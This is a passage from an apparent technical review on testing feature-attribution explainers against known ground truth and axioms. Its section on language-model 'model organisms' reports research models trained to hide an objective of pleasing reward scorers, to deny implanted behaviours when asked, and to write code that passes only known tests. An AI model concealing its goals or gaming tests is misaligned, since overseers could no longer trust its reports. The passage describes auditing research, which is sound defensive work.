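On the silhouettes, the best explainer depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity, but it did best on a second measure, which checks whether an explainer ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.932 on this measure, while the gradient scored 0.500, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME works on patches that separate the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

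### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Experimenters can also alter a real dataset so that a model has to use the planted feature to be accurate. A strong correlation between the feature and the label isn't enough to ensure this. In their 2020 study of debugging, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly matched the label, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a model trained on those images was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so it could have used either the animals or the backgrounds.

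Their own method removes the alternative:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are hard to tell apart.
2. Throw away the true labels and give each photograph a new one by coin toss.
3. Alter part of every photograph that got the positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue.
4. Train a network on the result, and keep it if it is more than 95% accurate on new photographs treated in the same way.

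After the second step, the bird itself carries no information about the label, so a network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time. The chance that such a network labels at least 95% of 200 test photographs correctly is less than one in $10^{43}$.

Of 100 networks, 70 passed. Zhou and colleagues ran five explainers on them: the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP, and Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer and weights each map by its average gradient. They then calculated how much of the total attribution fell inside the altered region $R$:

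$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

The correct figure is close to 100%, since nothing outside the region helps. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random numbers would have scored about 40%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but none of the five methods was consistently close to 100%.

The explainers had particular trouble with photographs that had no watermark. The network labels these negative because the watermark is missing, so a correct explanation would highlight the empty spot where it would have been. Explainers often missed that spot. LIME, for instance, tests parts of an image by covering them, which can remove a watermark but can't easily create one. Similarly, a patient whose X-ray lacks the hospital's tag could get a low pneumonia score because of that, and an explanation that attributes the score to healthy lungs.

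Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping some of the true labels. Suppose each photograph keeps its label with a probability of 70%, and a network is still perfectly accurate. Accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 70% with the bird alone, and 100% with the alteration. In a Shapley calculation on accuracy, the alteration adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes second, which averages to at least 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the credit. As more true labels were kept, SHAP's attributions to watermarks fell roughly as this calculation predicts, but its attributions to the other alterations did not. This mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the 69%, because SHAP divides up the output for one photograph, while the calculation divides up accuracy over all of them.

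The researchers did the same with text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network that used attention to combine the words was over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. An auditor relying on the attention weights would have had little chance of noticing that the articles mattered. One possible reason is that another part of the network mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention step, so the numbers for "beer" may already reflect the "the" before it.

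These experiments show that a network relies on a region or a set of words, but not how it uses each pixel inside the region. The networks are also unusual because they were trained on labels unrelated to birds or beer.

### Networks that some inputs cannot influence

A network's wiring can show which inputs affect its output more reliably than its accuracy can. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from an older test that arranges four photographs in a square, feeds the square to an ordinary network and applies an explainer to the network's output for the class of one photograph. The explainer's score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that photograph. But if two of the four show dogs, the second dog may really raise the network's output for the first dog's breed, so an explainer that highlights both could be right.

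In *DiFull*, each of the four photographs in a grid passes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end. The other three cannot affect its score, so any attribution to them is false. The researchers also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch explainers that highlight anything resembling the class. They ran the test on two standard image networks.

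The gradient and related methods were almost perfect, because the derivative of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM coloured both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have had any effect. It averages gradients over the whole square and so loses track of where they were zero. RISE was noisy for about half of the images, because its random masks cover connected and disconnected areas together and both get credit.

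Grad-CAM's error is clearly the explainer's fault. But the gradient's success follows from the definition of a derivative, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the older test, the same method applied to the input pixels put almost as much positive attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test attributions within the connected photograph. An explainer that highlighted that whole photograph evenly would get a perfect score without explaining anything about it.

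### Models that people can read

If a model is simple enough, experimenters can read the ground truth from its formula. Rahnama exempts only this type of test from the blame problem, because the truth comes from the same model that the explainer describes. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get the log-odds, and converts these into a probability.

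Even here, two evaluators can disagree about the truth. Take a model with weights (2, −1), no constant term, and an input of (0.5, 3):

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 |
| Value | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contribution to the log-odds | 1 | −3 |

Feature 1 is more important by the size of its weight, but feature 2 is more important by the size of its contribution. The log-odds are $1 - 3 = -2$, so the probability is 0.12. Setting feature 2 to zero would raise the probability to 0.73, while setting feature 1 to zero would lower it only to 0.05.

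Rahnama, like Rawal and colleagues, objects to using the weights because they are the same for every input. The contributions do vary with the input, but they are measured against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the average input, and that average is (0, 2.5), the contributions become $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, and feature 1 ranks first again. The average may be a more sensible baseline when zero isn't a possible value, as with blood pressure.

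The definition of truth also determines which explainer scores best, even though the model is fully known and neither explainer makes a mistake. The gradient of this model is always proportional to the weights, so it is perfect if the weights are the truth. Integrated Gradients, applied to the log-odds with a baseline of zero, returns exactly the contributions, 1 and −3, so it is perfect if the contributions are the truth.

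Logistic regression also leaves out the complications that make people want explainers for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore built neural networks by hand, choosing every weight themselves. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its task is to say which of several known colours covers the most pixels. It starts from units that recognise a single number. To detect the number $N$, it computes

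$$I_N(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

where $I_{>i}(x)$ is 0 for whole numbers up to $i$ and 1 for larger ones. For $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, an input of 7 gives $1 - 1 = 0$, and an input of 3 gives $0 - 0 = 0$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise a colour when all three respond. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a known colour therefore matters, and matters equally, while the background doesn't count.

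The explainers' performance depended on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed the researchers' test with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey only slightly lighter than black. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. An auditor of a real network has no true background colour to look up, and so can't learn from Integrated Gradients' pass which baseline to use.

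Zhang and colleagues also used their networks to check three perturbation tests, comparing the ranking of explainers under each test with the ranking under the ground truth. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Unfamiliar colours had no effect in one version of the network, but in the other they set off unpredictable responses, to imitate what a trained network may do with an off-distribution input.

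| Perturbation test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Removal of random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When unfamiliar colours disrupted the network, the insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This supports the worry about grey holes in photographs, at least for a network that the researchers designed to be disrupted in this way.

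### Language models with implanted behaviours

Nobody can build a capable language model by hand, so researchers train a particular behaviour into an existing one. They call the result a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. The ground truth is then a statement such as "this model flatters its users", which the explainer, or the person or program using it, has to discover.

In an *auditing game*, investigators know that a model has a hidden behaviour but not what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one with a model they had trained to please the automated systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. The teams had several techniques available, including sparse autoencoders, so their success doesn't show how much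 any one tool contributed. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

AuditBench uses a program instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, also in two ways. The milder method used only examples of replies that don't admit the behaviour, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalised admissions.

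The investigator was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them matched. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool. The table gives the overall success rates they report for individual tools.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success |
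|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Has the target continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations in the direction of honest answers | 22.3% |

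In the assisted versions, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The differences from ordinary chat are more informative than the absolute rates because ten guesses were allowed.

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals, but five others read or change its activations. On average, these five raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

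Some effects were much larger than those averages. On the easiest kind of target, the investigator found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

An audit can fail because of the investigator rather than the tool, as in tests with human participants. One target model had learned to write programs that pass only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering failed in a different way, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

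### Traces of the implanting

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise by themselves. They cite Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow topic changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. The average difference between the model's activations before and after training often reveals the topic. A tool could therefore pass the test by detecting that the model was recently trained on text about cakes, while revealing little about how it reaches an answer.

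Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of implanting a habit matters. They gave each small language model one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They also made *distilled* models by training a fresh model of a different family on the replies of one that already had the habit.

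Activation oracles then compared each model with its original. As in AuditBench, a language model had to infer the habit from the oracles' output without being told what it was.

| How the model acquired the habit | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% |
| Habit worked into the data of the model's ordinary training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
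| Distillation from models trained on pairs of better and worse replies | 5.6% |

Since the habits were about equally strong, strength can't explain most of these differences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used for direct training have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. A distilled model learns from replies in an ordinary style, so it may not have these traces.

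Minder and colleagues found that diluting the special data with ordinary text makes the traces harder to read, which suggests dilution as a remedy. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, success fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. The ranking of training methods also varied by habit and model family. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, though the researchers checked this for only one habit.

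The low figures may not be entirely due to errors by the oracles, which read activations from prompts unrelated to the habit. A model that prefers Italian food may have nothing about Italian food in its activations while it answers a question about geometry, and an oracle that reports nothing about food would then be right. The planted ground truth covers what the model does when someone brings up food, but doesn't establish whether the habit is present in its activations at other times.

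*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for such models. The model should reliably show the behaviour and keep its general abilities, and its prose and activations should not show obvious, unrealistic signs that the behaviour was implanted. The paper compares what earlier projects measured, including the auditing game and *The Model Organism Lottery*. Both reported how often the target behaviour appeared, but according to the comparison, neither checked whether the activations looked natural.

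### From known models to unknown ones

Zhang and colleagues justify tests on purpose-built models by arguing that an explainer that fails under controlled conditions can't be reliable in real use. They add that passing proves much less. An explainer is faithful for a class of models only if it works on every one of them, so a single failure is enough to refute a claim of faithfulness.

The logic is sound, but most users only need an explainer that works on their own model. Failure on a built model is evidence that an explainer will fail on a real one only if the built model is at least as easy to explain. This is plausible for language models with traces of narrow training, so a tool that can't read those traces is unlikely to do better on a fault that arose naturally. It is less plausible for the colour-counting network, in which a change of one shade in 256 can switch a detector off. Few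 trained networks are likely to respond so abruptly, so an explainer that does poorly on this one might still do well on a hospital's classifier.

An explainer's success on a built model carries over to a real one only if the built model is at least as hard to explain. Most of the successes in these experiments don't meet that condition. The tools that read activations helped in AuditBench mainly on the easiest targets, and Integrated Gradients passed with a baseline that only the network's designers could have known.

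The earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia classifiers shows what can go wrong when test results are wrongly assumed to apply to other models. With an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a flag was right 64% of the time. Those rates might come from tests with planted tags. If the catch rate on naturally faulty classifiers were lower by a factor of 2.5, the same as the drop from directly trained to distilled language models, it would be 32%, and the hospital could not detect the drop from the explanations alone. A flag would then be right in 32 of 77 cases, or 42%, and the share of reassuring explanations that are false would rise from 2% (20 of 875) to 7% (68 of 923).

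Researchers can make tests on known models more informative about real ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways and giving little weight to any one result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers, before explaining the real model, train similar ones that are certain to use a known feature and check that the explainer finds it. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and type of network, adding a tag to some images and reassigning the labels so that the model must use the tag. An explainer that missed the tag would be a poor choice for the real classifier. Finding it would show that the explainer can work on the hospital's kind of image and network, but only for a visible mark in a corner.

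## Checking explainers against stated properties

Results from specially built models help evaluate an explainer on other models only if they carry over. An *axiom* avoids this problem because it is a property that an explainer must satisfy for every model. A tester can therefore look for a violation on any model, including one simple enough to work out by hand. A violation cannot be blamed on an erratic model, because the property must hold however the model behaves.

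Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x) \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A network with a single input $x$ can use ReLU, a standard neural network component, to produce an output that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and this change must be due to $x$. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ an attribution of 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1.

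If the question is what caused the change from the baseline, the explainer is clearly at fault. But this judgment applies to the gradient method in general and doesn't establish that the gradient map of a particular X-ray is wrong. To find that out, the radiologist would need to know something about the classifier, namely whether its score has flattened out for that X-ray.

### Six axioms

Write $a_i(f)$ for the attribution that an explainer gives to feature $i$ of a model $f$, with a fixed input $x$ and baseline $x'$.

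- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient broke this axiom in the example.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the change in output, so $\sum_i a_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$.
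- **Linearity.** For any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $a_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\, a_i(f) + \beta\, a_i(g)$. If a hospital averages the scores of two classifiers, and the tag's attribution is 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, it must be 0.3 in the average.
- **The dummy property.** If the model's output never depends on a feature, that feature gets an attribution of zero.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

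The names vary. Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy property "Sensitivity(b)", and game theorists speak of null players and call completeness efficiency.

An explainer can satisfy most of these axioms and still be useless. For example, an explainer that divides the change in output equally among all the features satisfies every axiom except the dummy property. One that always returns zeros satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, the dummy property and symmetry.

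Several established explainers fail too. Guided Backpropagation breaks sensitivity for much the same reason as the gradient. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but breaks implementation invariance, as these two networks demonstrate:

$$P = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \qquad Q = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$P$ and $Q$ give the same output for every input. For an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions to the two features are:

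| Explainer | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT works backwards through the network. At each ReLU it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. The input to the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 in $P$ and from 0 to 1 in $Q$, while the output rises from 0 to 1 in both, so the ratio is ½ in $P$ and 1 in $Q$. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such ratios do not obey the chain rule, which guarantees that derivatives give the same result however a network breaks the calculation into steps.

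### Uniqueness results

If only one explainer satisfied a convincing set of axioms, that would settle which explainer to use. A classical theorem about Shapley values comes close to this. Given a payoff for every group of players, exactly one division among the players satisfies the four Shapley axioms. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists these as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity (a part of linearity).

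However, the theorem takes the payoffs as given, while an explainer has to define the model's output when features are absent. The Shapley values are therefore unique only for a given definition. The observational definition can break the dummy property as stated above. In the earlier example, it gave the shadow 0.15 although the model ignored the shadow. This is consistent with the theorem because knowing about the shadow changed the payoffs.

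Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only *path methods*, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy property, linearity and completeness. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients, which takes the straight route, is the only path method that respects symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley calculation, as an average over many routes, satisfies the same axioms.

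*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing a project's cost, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the theorem doesn't apply. In particular, the axioms don't rule out paths that double back.

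For example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, one route from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (½, 1) goes straight to (1, 0), then up to (1, 1), then back to (½, 1). The output stays at 0 on the first stretch, rises to 1 as $x_2$ grows and falls to ½ as $x_1$ shrinks. The attributions are therefore −½ for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which add up to the total change in output, ½. An explainer that uses such routes satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives $x_1$ a negative attribution even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output.

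Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from baseline towards input never lowers the output. An explainer that satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy property must be an average over routes that never double back, subject to some technical conditions for networks with ReLUs.

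*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) singles out the straight path by adding *affine scale invariance* to symmetry. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper also proves that other sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients. But the method isn't always defined. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the derivatives don't exist.

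The corrected theorems are sound, but they only establish which explainer follows from which axioms, so someone who rejects an axiom has no reason to accept the explainer that depends on it.

### Disputed axioms

Implementation invariance is the clearest case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that it requires attributions to ignore every aspect of how a model is built, so they cannot explain how the earlier networks A and B differ in mechanism. DeepLIFT's attributions for network $Q$, 2 and −1, literally describe the network's last step, in which one branch supplies 2 and the other subtracts 1. They are a reasonable account of the mechanism but would mislead someone comparing how two models respond to their inputs.

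Sensitivity also assumes that an explanation should account for the output's change from the baseline. In the ReLU example, a slight change in $x$ around 2 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is correctly 0. This value is wrong only as an account of the change from the baseline. A patient who asks whether slightly lower blood pressure would reduce a risk score needs the gradient. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat choosing an explainer as choosing which axioms to keep.

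Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the usual axioms leave too little choice. They prove that if a model depends on a single feature, completeness and the dummy property alone determine the attribution: the feature gets $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$ and every other feature gets zero. With linearity added, the attributions for a smooth model equal

$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

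Here $x_0$ can be any point, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication of the gradient and the change in the input. The remainder comes from the model's curvature. It is zero for a linear model, so every explainer that satisfies the three axioms gives the same answer in that case.

With some restrictions on the explainer, they also bound the remainder by $\tfrac{1}{2} L d M$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature and $L$ measures how strongly the explainer reacts to changes in the model. They suggest that known weaknesses of multiplying the gradient by the input, such as behaving like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to other explainers. The bound gives this limited support, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $d = 10{,}000$, so the remainder could be large unless the model is very nearly linear. In the one-feature ReLU example, the gradient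 multiplied by the input gives 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define attributions for very simple models, which output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and build up other models as sums of these. One natural choice for two features between 0 and 1 leads to

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy \qquad\qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 f(x, x_2)\, dx$$

so each feature's attribution is the average output with that feature fixed. Abandoning the dummy property has a cost, though. If the model is just $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the second feature gets ½ for every input, although the model ignores it. Subtracting the model's average output would correct this example. Their framework allows other choices of building block, but then a user has to justify the building block instead of the axioms.

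### Axioms that conflict

Some desirable properties are incompatible, so an explainer can't be expected to have all of them. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no attribution method can in general be both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*. Roughly, a method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point the user towards a change that achieves the desired outcome, and robust if its attributions don't jump when the input changes slightly.

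For example, suppose a model approves an applicant whose score is at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their score by at most 1. An applicant at 0.5 can only be approved by raising their score, so the attribution must be positive. At −0.5 it must be negative. If the attribution varies smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives an applicant no direction even though approval is within reach. The model is well defined, and no better explainer could avoid the problem. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several attributions instead of one.

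*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) similarly proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking that places all of them can be both faithful and stable. Suppose the tag and the scanner's dark border almost always occur together. One training run may produce a classifier that uses the tag, and the next may produce one that uses the border. A faithful ranking has to change between the two, so it can't be stable. In experiments with two features of equal effect, SHAP rankings flipped at a rate near 50%, regardless of how strong the correlation was. When one effect was larger by 0.10, the rate was still 48% with one version of SHAP and 34% with another. Such flips can accurately reflect training that settles on one feature or the other by chance, so they don't by themselves show that SHAP is unreliable.

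Other recent proposals make stability an axiom. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets out four requirements, which concern small changes to the input, redundant features, updates to the model and shifts in the data. According to its own analysis, random explanations that don't depend on the model trivially satisfy the requirement about updates. A user who selected explainers for stability alone could therefore choose one that gives no information about the model.

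### Testing axioms on trained networks

Proofs apply to an explainer's definition, and software often computes an approximation. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, therefore test axioms by experiment. Their test of the dummy property works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise and an image network trained on ImageNet.
2. Adjust the pixels in one patch until the network responds to it with class A.
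3. Adjust a second patch until the network responds to it with class B, while making sure that adding or removing this patch barely affects the score for class A, with or without the first patch.
4. Ask the explainer why the network gave class A its score. The second patch should get no credit.

They repeated this on 1,000 images. In another test, a single patch raised the score for one class but not another, so the explanations of the two scores should have differed. In a third, either of two patches was enough for the full score, so both should have received credit. The table includes Extremal Perturbation, an explainer that searches for the smallest region that preserves the network's output.

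| Explainer | Credit to irrelevant patch (lower is better) | Similarity across classes, one patch (lower is better) | Shared credit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

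Khakzar and colleagues take DeepSHAP's result as confirmation that its approximation breaks the axioms of the Shapley value. They also warn against reading the last column alone. Guided Backpropagation splits credit between the two patches largely because it assigns credit to everything, including the irrelevant patch.

The score for Integrated Gradients is more surprising, because the method provably satisfies the dummy property. But the proof covers only features that never affect the output. The irrelevant patch had little or no effect when it was fully present or fully absent, but Integrated Gradients also runs the network on faded versions of it, which may well have had an effect. The patches also weren't perfectly irrelevant, since removing one changed the output by about 7% on average.

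The experiment therefore doesn't refute the proof, but it shows that the dummy property rules out little in practice. In an ordinary image network, almost every pixel affects the output for some combination of the other pixels, so the property doesn't constrain how much credit those pixels receive. An explainer can satisfy it while crediting a patch that made no practical difference to the output being explained.

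Rao and colleagues used disconnected photographs and got the opposite ranking, with the gradient ahead of Grad-CAM. The rankings differ because their experiment tests whether a feature could ever affect the model's output, while this one tests whether it did for the given input.

### Attributions that fit opposite models

An explainer may satisfy every axiom on a user's list without answering the user's question. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models with one feature:

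$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = 4\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The output of $g$ rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls and passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models' outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. Yet at the input, a slightly higher $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. If $x$ is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score, the explanation is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise the score or lower it.

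Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which they revised in 2024, turn this into a general result. They treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output increases with this feature near the input" and "it decreases". Two numbers describe the user's success:

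- *Sensitivity*, in the statistical sense, is the probability of answering "increases" when that is true, for whichever increasing model gives the worst result.
- *Specificity* is the probability of answering "decreases" when that is true, again for the worst model.

Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "increases" with probability $p$ gets a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for any explainer that is complete and linear, and any rule for interpreting its attributions,

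$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The result assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy, and that the baseline is not confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input. A short argument that also uses the dummy property shows why these conditions matter. We can add to any model $f$ a function $h$ of one feature that is zero at the baseline and at the input but has a steep slope at the input. By completeness and the dummy property, every attribution for $h$ is zero, so by linearity the attributions for $f + h$ are the same as for $f$. But $h$ can have any slope at the input, so $f + h$ can increase or decrease there at any rate. In the example, $h = g - f$, which rises to 1.5 halfway between the baseline and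 the input and then returns to zero. The class of models must be rich enough to allow such a bump, and the baseline must be far enough from the input for the bump to fit between them.

Since both models get an attribution of 1, the user must respond to them in the same way. If the user answers "increases" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1 - p$ for $g$, so the worst-case probabilities of a right answer can't add up to more than 1.

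Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to other questions, including whether a model depends on a spurious feature and what a person could change to get a different decision. An attribution of zero is no more reliable than a positive one. For example, the model $4x(1 - x)$ outputs 0 at both the baseline of 0 and the input of 1, so the feature gets an attribution of zero, even though lowering the feature to 0.5 would raise the output to 1.

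Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That describes a conflict between axioms, like the one Fokkema and colleagues found. The theorem involves no such conflict, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues instead argue that satisfying those axioms does not answer the user's question.

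They also ran experiments on eight datasets, using trained networks not designed as counterexamples. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing there too. These results matter because a theorem about the worst model doesn't show how often such models occur.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap inside language models. It applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method to the features of a sparse autoencoder and compared their rankings with the measured effects of editing those features. In one arm of the experiment, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects, so their agreement did not show that they had found the features that mattered.

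Some of the mismatch may come from the editing. The study suggests that deleting a feature spreads its activation over many others, each of which changes too little to detect, so a null result doesn't prove that no feature carries the effect. Attributions computed for an individual text also still predicted the direction of an effect better than global ones did.

### How much depends on the worst case?

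An obvious objection to Bilodeau and colleagues is that requiring guarantees for the worst model is too strict. Suppose 1,000 credit models give income an attribution of 1. In 950 of them, the output rises steadily up to the applicant's income, and in the other 50 it starts to fall before that point. A user who always answers "increases" is right 95% of the time, but does no better than guessing by the theorem's measure, because the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is 0.

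The reply is fair, but this example depends mostly on an assumption about credit models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about average performance, and any average depends on which models it covers. A bank that forbids its models to penalise higher income can rely on the sign of an attribution far more than an auditor who knows nothing about the model.

The basic problem doesn't require a highly non-linear function. The function $g$ bends only once between the baseline and the input, and two ReLUs are enough to compute it. Some still consider the theorem unsurprising because they take it to be about very complex models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), for example, describes it as saying that a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear function. The paper also presents its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and as a remedy it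 gives attributions to groups of features.

Critics have made the same complaint about counterexamples to SHAP. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) responds that there are arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no features and outputs for which SHAP scores can mislead a decision-maker. It finds the same problem in regression models, including some with a limit on how fast the output can change. Such models could still be rare in practice, and experiments are needed to measure how often trained models behave this way.

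Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask which assumptions would make an explanation informative. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the observed output for one input. An explanation then rules out some of these. They call it *informative* only if it leaves a less complex set of models, measured by *Rademacher complexity*, which is roughly how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

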